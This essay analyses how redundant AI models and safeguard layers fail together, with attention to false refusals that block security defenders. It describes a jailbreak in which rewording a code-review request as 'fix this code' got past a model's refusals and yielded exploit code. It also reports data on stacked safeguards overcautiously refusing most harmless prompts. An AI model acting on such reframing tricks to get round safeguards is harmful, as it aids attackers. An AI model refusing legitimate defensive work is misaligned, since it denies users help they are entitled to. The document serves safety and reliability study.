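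Text may not contain the equivalent of a phase angle. A responder who finds an exploit on a server and an intruder who has just bought it may both ask, in the same words, what it does and which systems it works against. If 95 of every 100 people who send that request are defenders, a refusal layer that uses only the text must either turn away the 95 or help the other five. Adjusting the threshold can't separate the two groups, because their requests receive the same score.

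Some requests are easier. For example, the framework by Linder and colleagues could allow a request for a timeline of a finished intrusion, no matter who sent it. When the same answer would help both a defender and an attacker, the provider needs a signal from outside the text, such as an identity it checked before the incident. Like the channel between two relays, that signal has to keep working during the emergency.

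## Experiments on whether diverse safeguards and models fail together

A test modeled on the relay standard would show how one AI service behaves in an emergency. A user who keeps a second service as a backup also needs to know how often both refuse the same request. Software engineers have studied a similar question since the 1980s, first with programs written by people and recently with AI models. Most of their results concern wrong answers or undetected misuse, and only a few concern false refusals.

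### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

N-version programming is a way to make critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. By the mid-1980s, engineers had put pairs of separately written programs into the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and into Swedish railway signals.

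In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Working separately from the same specification, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

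Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

Using two universities did not help, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the same mistakes as the others. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed the difficulty of the problem rather than the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

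Programs that share a mistake do not always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Two AI models could likewise share an overcautious habit and still refuse different requests, so their refusals have to be compared request by request.

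Knight and Leveson did not conclude that redundancy is useless, and their published counts show why. In the million tests, the average program failed 702 times, and the average pair failed together about 13 times. That is about 36 times as often as independence predicts, but only one fifty-fourth as often as a single program failed. Advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it.

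### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

A year before the experiment was published, Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) showed that separate teams are not enough to produce independent failures. Of all the programs that competent programmers might write for a specification, θ(x) is the share that fail on input x. θ is near zero for easy inputs and higher for difficult ones.

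Now pick two of the programs at random. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and the authors had no contact, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, so programs from separate teams will normally fail together more often than independence predicts. In Knight and Leveson's data, the variance term accounts for about 97% of the joint failures of an average pair. The earlier two-state example is the special case in which θ has one value in normal times and another in the emergency.

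For refusals, x is a legitimate request and θ(x) is the share of available models that refuse it. Suppose θ(x) is 60%. A majority vote among three models would then refuse the request 65% of the time, which is worse than asking one model. But a user can see a refusal and try another model, so one model that answers is enough. All three would refuse only 22% of the time. Fallback models are therefore useful even when refusals overlap so much that voting would do worse than a single model.

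### Designs with different weak points

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, two versions can fail together less often than they would if they failed independently. This was impossible in the earlier cases because a variance can't be negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* lists different programming languages and different testing techniques among the ways a project might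 try to achieve a negative covariance.

Suppose half of a user's requests contain computer code and half describe violence. Service A falsely refuses 8% of the code requests and 2% of the violence requests, and service B does the reverse. Each averages 5%, so if their refusals were independent, they would both refuse 0.25% of requests. Two services like A would both refuse 0.34% of requests, while A and B would both refuse 0.16%.

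A buyer can't tell from the formula which two products have a low covariance. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) accept that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but warn that it is hard to work out how much more, because that requires assessing the dependence between the particular versions.

### The experiment repeated with AI agents

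In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the same kind of 200-case entry test. They then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
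| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average joint failures per pair of programs | about 13 | about 57 |

The last row is calculated from the published counts. For someone who wants a backup, the average pair is a better guide than the comparison with independence in the two rows above. In the average pair, adding a second program cut failures about 54-fold for the students and only about sevenfold for the AI agents. The comparison with independence makes the AI programs look less correlated, with 3.7 times as many joint failures as independence predicts, against ten times for the students' programs. But one very bad AI program failed 10,469 times, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance and so lowers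 the ratio.

Nearly all of the overlap comes from one set of inputs. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to two launch conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

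Mixing products made little difference. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent product and 55% of pairs from different products. The figure for pairs in different languages was also 55%.

Ron and colleagues still consider N-version programming useful, because majority votes among three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. Most of that gain came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without it, single programs failed 173 times on average and trios about 136. All 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent passed every test, so on this task a buyer would have done better to use Codex alone than to take a majority vote among a random mix of programs. But the buyer could have learned this only by testing, and another specification might have favored another agent.

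### Fixed rules and AI judges

The coding agents differed in vendor, model and language, but all were language models. Yang included a different kind of safeguard, a layer of 174 fixed text patterns, alongside four AI judges. Each layer decided whether to block each of 1,119 labeled agent actions, 560 of which it should have blocked.

The two judges from the beta-factor example each missed 10.5% of those 560, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their misses were independent, that overlap would be 1.1%. The rule layer missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

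Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers: how many independent layers, each about as good as the real ones, would produce the same joint miss rate. The formula is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of their product. The two judges give ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge adds the equivalent of a third of a layer. The rules and the judge come to just over 2. A value of 1 means complete overlap only when the layers have equal miss rates. With unequal rates the minimum is higher, and Yang reports it next to each result.

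Across all pairs and both ways of scoring a "review" verdict, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge to 1.8 to 2.1. Pairing DeepSeek, a judge from another vendor, with each of the other judges gave about 1.3 to 1.4 layers, much the same as pairing judges from a single vendor. Using a different mechanism therefore added much more independence than using a different vendor, which added very little.

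Yang does not call the rules and the judges independent, because a formal test could not establish independence. The result was also weaker on an outside collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases and the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. An independent layer can still miss many cases. The rule layer missed 53% of the actions in a set that covered cloud systems and other areas its rules did not target.

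Yang then added rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth. The full stack caught no additional actions, because a combination of three judges already caught everything the new rules did. Similarly, if a fallback model learns to answer more of the requests that the user's main service already answers, its average refusal rate falls but the joint refusal rate doesn't change.

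### Wrong answers across providers

Other researchers have compared models from many companies on ordinary test questions. Yang cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that when two models from different vendors are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more than half the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more correlated as their capabilities increase.

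In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict this overlap without testing for it directly. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed the answers of each pair of models together, as a program does when it makes a ZIP file. Texts that share patterns take less space when compressed together. After correcting for how often each character appears, Tieman and Markou used the result to measure how differently two models write.

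Across all 703 pairs of models and ten sets of test questions, pairs that wrote more differently gave the same wrong answers less often, even after adjusting for ability and for similarity in meaning. The association was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216, but it had the same direction on all ten sets. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs made the same mistakes more often than chance. Comparing how models write might help a buyer shorten a list of candidate backups, but it is too weak a guide to replace a test of the final two.

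It is also unclear how far this applies to refusals. Companies all want their models to answer test questions correctly, but they disagree about what a model should refuse. In the student cyber defense competition, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about three times as often as Llama 3.3. Refusals could therefore overlap less than wrong answers do. But Ghanem lists "common refusal and hardening habits" among the likely results of training models on the same safety data. This is a hypothesis, and it could be true of only some providers.

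### Overlap in false alarms

Yang's study has one direct result on wrongly blocked actions. The rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. Six of these actions were flagged by both, compared with about one expected by chance. All six were commands that looked like data theft or network probing.

This pair's misses showed no significant overlap. So two safeguards can miss harm independently and still wrongly block the same legitimate work, if that work looks suspicious on the surface. Each of the other four judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules. Six cases are too few to say much about DeepSeek's model, and Yang does not build on them, but they are a reason not to use overlap in misses to estimate overlap in false refusals.

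In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured false refusals in a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open-weight model from 2023. Under deliberate attack, the overlap between any two safeguards was no greater than the overlap between two runs of the same attack without safeguards, so the researchers could not attribute the overlap to the safeguards.

They also sent 100 harmless prompts through each safeguard separately and then through the full stack:

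| How the false refusal rate was obtained | Share of harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Vicuna with no added safeguard | 8% |
| Strictest single safeguard | 39% |
| Prompts that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone | 60% |
| The same, if the safeguards refused independently | 81% |
| The assembled stack | 83% |

The gap between 60% and 81% shows that the safeguards tended to refuse the same harmless prompts. Part of that overlap comes from Vicuna itself, which refuses eight of the prompts without any safeguard, and each safeguard's rate includes those eight. If they are counted only once, the rate expected under independence is about 68%, which leaves a smaller gap.

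More surprisingly, the assembled stack refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction to be cautious, and later safeguards react to the changed text. A provider therefore can't calculate its service's false refusal rate from testing each part alone, even with perfect data on how their refusals overlap.

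### The price of another layer

Services usually add layers of safeguards to reduce the misuse they miss. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, a separate model trained to recognize harmful text accounted for almost all of the reduction in missed misuse. With only that guard model, 3% of harmful requests got through and the service refused 26% of the harmless prompts. With all seven safeguards, 2.3% of harmful requests got through, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. False refusals rose to 83%. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for overcautious refusals, they rose from 35% to 99.5%.

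These refusal rates are far too high to represent a commercial service, and a provider would presumably notice if its product refused four in five harmless requests, but the trend is still informative. The first good layer may stop enough misuse to justify its false refusals, but each later layer adds more false refusals and may have little misuse left to catch.

A provider should look for layers that miss different attacks but wrongly block the same legitimate requests. The rules and the DeepSeek judge in Yang's study come close to this. Both flagged the same six harmless actions, so together they flagged 28 of the 246, compared with about 33 if their false alarms had been independent.

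The provider could also block an action only when two layers agree. The rule layer and the judge in the earlier example would then almost never block a harmless action, because they had at most one false alarm in common. But a harmful action would get through if either layer missed it, so the miss rate would rise from 1.3% to about 23%. Sending disagreements to a human reviewer would avoid most of these errors if the reviewer were quick, but a quick review is least likely during an emergency.

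### Calculating joint refusal from test results

None of these experiments measured how often competing commercial services refuse the same legitimate request. The proposed study of security teams would supply that data. Its basic result would be a table with a row for each request, a column for each service, and a mark for each refusal.

Suppose researchers send 1,000 legitimate requests from past incidents to three services. Service A, the team's usual choice, refuses 300 of them. These invented results compare B and C as fallbacks:

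| | A with fallback B | A with fallback C |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the fallback refuses | 200 | 260 |
| Requests both refuse | 150 | 60 |
| The same, if refusals were independent | 60 | 78 |
| Covariance | +0.09 | −0.018 |
| Share of A's refusals that the fallback answers | 50% | 80% |
| Equivalent services, by Yang's formula | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The joint refusal rate is 15% with B and 6% with C. The share of A's refusals that the fallback answers is the most useful row for the team, because it gives the chance of getting help after a refusal. The covariance and the number of equivalent services are better for comparing pairs whose refusal rates differ.

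The pairwise figures don't determine how often all three services refuse the same request. All three could refuse anywhere from 0 to 60 requests, so the researchers have to count those rows directly.

Sending each request several times shows how much of the overlap is due to chance. Of the 150 requests that A and B both refused, 100 might be requests that both always refuse. The other 50 might come from a group of 200 that each service refuses at random half the time. If the team retried all 150 on both services, both would refuse the 100 again but only about 12 or 13 of the 50, cutting joint refusals to about 113.

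A sample of 1,000 requests would measure an emergency joint refusal rate of 15% to within about two percentage points, but it is far too small for ordinary weeks. If the true rate were 0.04%, as in the two-state example, the most likely count would be zero, which would rule out only rates above about 0.3%. Finding ten joint refusals would take about 25,000 requests. Yang had the same problem with one set of 129 harmful actions. The rules and a judge never missed the same action in that set, so Yang could not tell from it which combination was best.

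The researchers would also need to repeat the test whenever a provider changes its settings. In Yang's study, two runs of Claude Sonnet, recorded as the same version, wrongly flagged 6 and 76 of the same 379 harmless actions. The instructions and the way of submitting the actions differed between the runs. Yang has published every layer's verdict on each of those actions, so anyone can already calculate how often the layers' false alarms coincide. However, the layers were judging an agent's commands rather than answering a person's requests.

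## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: rerouted requests and a government withdrawal

In the experiments above, researchers chose which models or safeguards to pair. Anthropic itself built a pairing into Claude Fable 5, with the older and weaker Opus 4.8 as Fable's backup. Anthropic released Fable on June 9, 2026, and had to change part of that arrangement within two days. A day later, the US government forced the company to withdraw the model.

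### The hidden safeguard

Like their 5.1 successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to everyone and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defending critical software. Fable's safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Fable's output), and the development of leading AI models.

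Only the safeguards on AI development were hidden. Anthropic wrote in the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), that they "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting its weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It was worried that Fable could help other developers build equally powerful models with weaker safeguards.

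After researchers objected, Anthropic apologized on June 11. "We made the wrong trade-off," it wrote in a statement quoted by WinBuzzer (2026). It said it would now visibly reroute flagged requests about AI development to Claude Opus 4.8, "the same as our safeguards for cyber and bio". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* welcomed the quick change but said it did not fully address the broken trust.

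Security teams were therefore never subject to the hidden safeguard, at least by Anthropic's account.

### Where flagged cybersecurity requests go

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the current arrangement for Fable 5 and 5.1 but does not mention Fable 5.2, released in November. In Anthropic's apps, requests about offensive techniques, such as building exploits or malware, go to Opus 4.8. Fable can help with routine security work, but Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates".

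The safeguards check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user did not write, such as an attack log, can trigger them. Once the conversation switches to Opus, which can also refuse, it stays there until the user switches back. The log may then trigger the safeguards again because it is still part of the conversation.

Software that calls Fable directly receives a refusal by default, labeled with a category such as "cyber", and the developer has to turn on rerouting or write a retry. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers can name up to three backup models from a list that Anthropic permits. The company charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in categories where it measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for cyber refusals, which suggests that false positives are more common there.

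The same document warns that if the backup model is overloaded or the customer has reached their usage limit for it, the customer gets the original refusal. It says developers should allow for the number of refusals they expect, "or fallbacks degrade to refusals under load". In the earlier two-state example, the refusal rate rises from 2% to 50% in an emergency, so the backup would receive 25 times as many requests as usual even if the total number of requests stayed the same. If the team had planned only for an ordinary week, the backup could become overloaded during the emergency.

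Among other current models, Opus 5 and 5.5 reroute or block a narrow set of higher-risk requests, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can also be stricter with users flagged as high risk, and a responder flagged by mistake could not undo the stricter treatment by rewording a request.

### What a responder can do next

In an example with invented numbers, a responder asks a model to analyze 100 pieces of a log. The safeguards flag 40 of them, and the weaker model would answer 30 of those 40.

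| How the provider handles flagged requests | Full-strength answers | Answers labeled as coming from the weaker model | No answer | Answers of unknown quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Announced rerouting | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Silent degradation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

After an outright refusal, the responder knows which 40 pieces to send elsewhere or read by hand. With announced rerouting, only ten pieces need this, though another 30 answers may need a closer look. With silent degradation, 60 answers are as good as usual, but the responder can't tell which, so they have to check all 100 or risk missing a stolen credential. An automatic fallback wouldn't start either, because the software would receive 100 successful replies.

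Hiding refusals does help the provider, because a visible refusal shows an attacker what the model won't answer. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, by the firm's founder Katie Moussouris, notes that the presence or absence of a denial is likely to leak information. But rerouting gives an attacker little he couldn't get by asking Opus directly, so it is a low-risk way for a provider to reduce the harm of false refusals. Its main weakness is that both models come from the same company and may refuse the same request.

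### The order of June 12

The withdrawal began with a safety test by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic showed their unpublished report to Moussouris, who describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the output, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic says that in one case Fable produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

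Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy raised the finding with White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or take the models down. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

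The letter required government approval before any foreign national could use the models, even inside the United States, because export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not bar. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable the word "hi" about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

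In the series model of refusal layers, the order added a layer that blocked every request, including harmless ones. The concern was that misuse by some users would be missed, but all users lost service because Anthropic lacked the information to apply a narrower restriction.

The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, and Willison received an error message directing him to Opus 4.8. But under the rules Anthropic now publishes, software set to reroute refused requests would not have switched models automatically, because only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers that fallback. Developers need a separate fallback for when a model becomes unavailable.

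### The government's case and Anthropic's

Anthropic had warned that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release, and only Fable's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the administration, argued that a bypass of those safeguards was serious. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". A White House official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came unexpectedly, with a 90-minute deadline.

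The government also had doubts about who was using Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when asked. According to Tom's Hardware, an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House did not raise Chinese access in their talks about the bypass.

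Anthropic agreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. The company said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that no provider can make a model impossible to jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

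Anthropic's later tests support its view of this bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic has a stake in the result, and Moussouris read the report at its invitation, but the government has not published a competing analysis. Withdrawing Fable prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't do with the remaining models, and this evidence suggests there was almost none. The government's better argument is that one bypass may lead to a worse one. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

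### The price of getting the model back

The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1, about 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without making the model worse for defenders, and the result roughly matched her prediction. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and describes the blocked behavior as routine defensive work.

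The stricter classifier was therefore in place when Fable refused much of Hugging Face's log analysis in July, but nobody has shown that it caused those refusals.

### Effects on defenders

No public report appears to link a breach, a delayed repair or a failed incident response to the withdrawal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustrated customers and experiments that ended early. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told the publication that many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test defensive methods. She expected the halt to leave defenders less time to prepare, but the article does not measure how much less.

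Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized the letter and said the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". The letter is good evidence that professionals valued the models, but the signers wrote it within two days of the shutdown, before they could know what harm the shutdown would do.

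The loss was probably greatest for the organizations using Mythos. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and it already sent many security requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Anthropic reports in the system card that, because of this rerouting, Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Defenders who used Fable to repair code without triggering the safeguards also lost something, since the Amazon technique relied on that same work.

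### One government and two providers

Two weeks after the order, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model.

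OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, whereas Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. OpenAI's customers also kept the access they already had. The White House cleared GPT-5.6 after technical tests, and OpenAI set its general release for July 9 (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

From June 26 to July 1, most users could get neither company's newest model. The two companies compete and had trained their models separately, but both answer to the same government, which was the coupling factor. Older models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 remained available, so these users lost the best models but still had AI help.

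A hypothetical example shows how much such a link could matter. If two providers each lost their best model on 2% of days, and the losses were independent, both models would be unavailable at the same time for about three and a half hours a year. If half of each provider's losses came from orders that covered both, a beta factor of 0.5, the overlap would be nearly four days a year. Two government actions in one month are too few to estimate the real beta factor. Choosing a foreign model would avoid some American orders but not all risk of government restrictions, since American lawmakers have also proposed limits on Chinese open-weight models.

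A government could also restrict models because of an emergency. A test result triggered the June order, but a wave of AI-assisted attacks would give officials more reason to restrict models just when defenders needed them more. Such an order would be a different kind of common-cause initiator from the Hugging Face intrusion, because it would stop even requests that contain nothing suspicious.

Governments can also make providers more likely to fail together without issuing an order. Moussouris argues that every American developer is now under pressure to make its guardrails too sensitive, for fear of being singled out next. That is plausible, but she offers no measurements from other companies, and Anthropic later moved the other way, with Fable 5.1 blocking fewer defensive sessions than Fable 5.

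Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. A low score might have given officials a reason to leave Fable running in June. But all four criteria measure misuse that safeguards miss, and none measures how many legitimate requests a fix would block. The power-grid standard requires relays both to detect faults and to allow emergency load. If every provider adopted the scale without a similar requirement to protect legitimate requests, they could all respond to the same jailbreak by blocking the same defensive work.

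## Verified access and the attack on OpenCode in October 2026

Verified access helps a provider tell defenders from attackers who send the same requests. The provider checks a user's identity and purpose, then relaxes some refusals for that user. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this to security teams, and their programs cover incident response. But a team that first applies during an attack may not hear back until the attack is over.

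### Applying and getting approved

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it as part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program followed in April. The lower tiers, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access, cover defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis. Higher tiers also allow offensive work, such as breaking into systems with the owner's permission, and require stricter checks.

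This table compares the lower tiers under the current terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and on OpenAI's Daybreak pages:

| | Anthropic's Defense Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Organizations, governments, and adults on eligible paid plans |
| Identity check | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Organizations add their legal name, address and registration number. | An ID check. Organizations add basic business information. |
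| Account security | Multi-factor sign-in, and access keys replaced at least every seven days | For individuals, a physical security key |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | None stated |
| Models with relaxed refusals | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Data retention | Required, with some exceptions | Approval does not include zero data retention |

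A company's administrator has to submit the application, which describes the team's security work. The provider then checks the applicant's identity and decides. OpenAI warns that buying its products does not guarantee approval. Anthropic may turn down an organization that it can't identify, or one that a government might force to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

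Approval often has no effect until someone turns the access on. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan and its developer platform, an administrator must assign the access to particular roles or workspaces. At OpenAI, an administrator must enable Daybreak for the user or project, and then it has to be turned on for each request. In the Codex app the switch is off by default, so a responder who forgets to turn it on gets the ordinary refusals. An approved team can therefore still face refusals during an overnight incident if the access has not been enabled and its only administrator is asleep.

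Adding people in a hurry can also backfire. Anthropic caps its Red Team Access tier at 75 people, including every administrator. A company on the developer platform that exceeds the cap loses that tier's access in all its workspaces until it is back under. Defense Access has no default cap, so it suits an incident that may involve half the engineering department.

### Refusals that remain

Neither company says in its terms how much refusals fall after approval. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some refusals and classifier blocks even for permitted work. In a September letter posted by its customer Fintable (2026), Anthropic tells approved users to report suspected false positives through a form so that its staff can review the specific block. Such reports should improve the classifiers, but a responder needs the model's answer before the review is finished.

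Anthropic's program relaxes only cybersecurity safeguards. A drug company investigating stolen research files could still trigger the biology safeguards, since those apply in every tier.

OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue, the lower access tier, and a team needs Daybreak Red to relax them. A team with only Blue therefore has to choose between Astra with ordinary refusals and an older model with fewer. Anthropic's lower tier includes its strongest model, Mythos, but on other companies' cloud platforms Mythos becomes available only about five business days after approval.

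The programs also limit whom an approved team may help. By default, both cover work on the customer's own systems, although OpenAI also allows work on systems the customer has explicit permission to test. A security firm that uses Claude to respond to a client's breach needs a separate approval, which Anthropic aims to give in about a week.

### Monitoring and liability

Approved users give up some privacy in return for access. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff may review conversations that its software flags. It exempts organizations that already have permission to use Fable or Mythos without retention, and it plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. A team whose attack logs would contain live passwords should settle its data retention terms before an attack.

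OpenAI's contract for organizations explicitly permits incident response and malware analysis. It makes the customer responsible for everything done with the approved credentials, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

One clause requires the customer to notify OpenAI immediately if it reasonably suspects that someone else has used its approved credentials. An intruder inside a company's network gives the company reason to suspect this. The company would then have to replace the credentials, and OpenAI might suspend them first. That would make the intrusion a common-cause initiator, because the team would also lose access to the account with relaxed refusals. Keeping a spare set of credentials off the network would make that loss less likely.

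### The attack on OpenCode

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent from the company Anomaly. Its optional hosted service, Console, stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and calls the models with them, so team members never see the keys. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an intruder reached an old OpenCode system on the night of Friday, October 16, and may have exposed stored keys belonging to 1.4% of Console users. OpenCode emailed those users the next morning and told them to revoke the keys.

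On October 17, OpenCode said the incident was ongoing and that it was working with all three providers. On October 18, its co-founder Dax Raad wrote that attackers had been "non stop trying to attack our systems" for the past 48 hours.

There is much less evidence about refusals. An aggregator of social media posts quotes an OpenCode developer as writing on October 18 that AI models had helped for a while and "then started refusing", and that access to "daybreak blue" had since improved matters. OpenCode's announcement and its email to users, quoted in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026), concern the exposed keys and do not mention refusals.

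So the case for Daybreak Blue rests on a remark made during the attack. The remark doesn't specify which models refused, what they refused or how often. The mention of Daybreak suggests that at least one of the models was OpenAI's, but the team could also have turned to OpenAI after another company's model refused. It is also unclear whether OpenCode applied before or during the attack. If it applied during the attack, OpenAI approved it within about two days, perhaps faster than usual because the companies were already in contact about the stolen keys.

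The change from helping to refusing is the most interesting detail. It could have at least three causes:

- The requests changed. Early questions may have been about closing an entry point, and later ones may have included the attackers' code.
- The conversation filled up with suspicious material, so that the safeguards flagged even a harmless question at the end of it.
- The provider flagged the account after hours of security work and began to treat its owner as a possible attacker.

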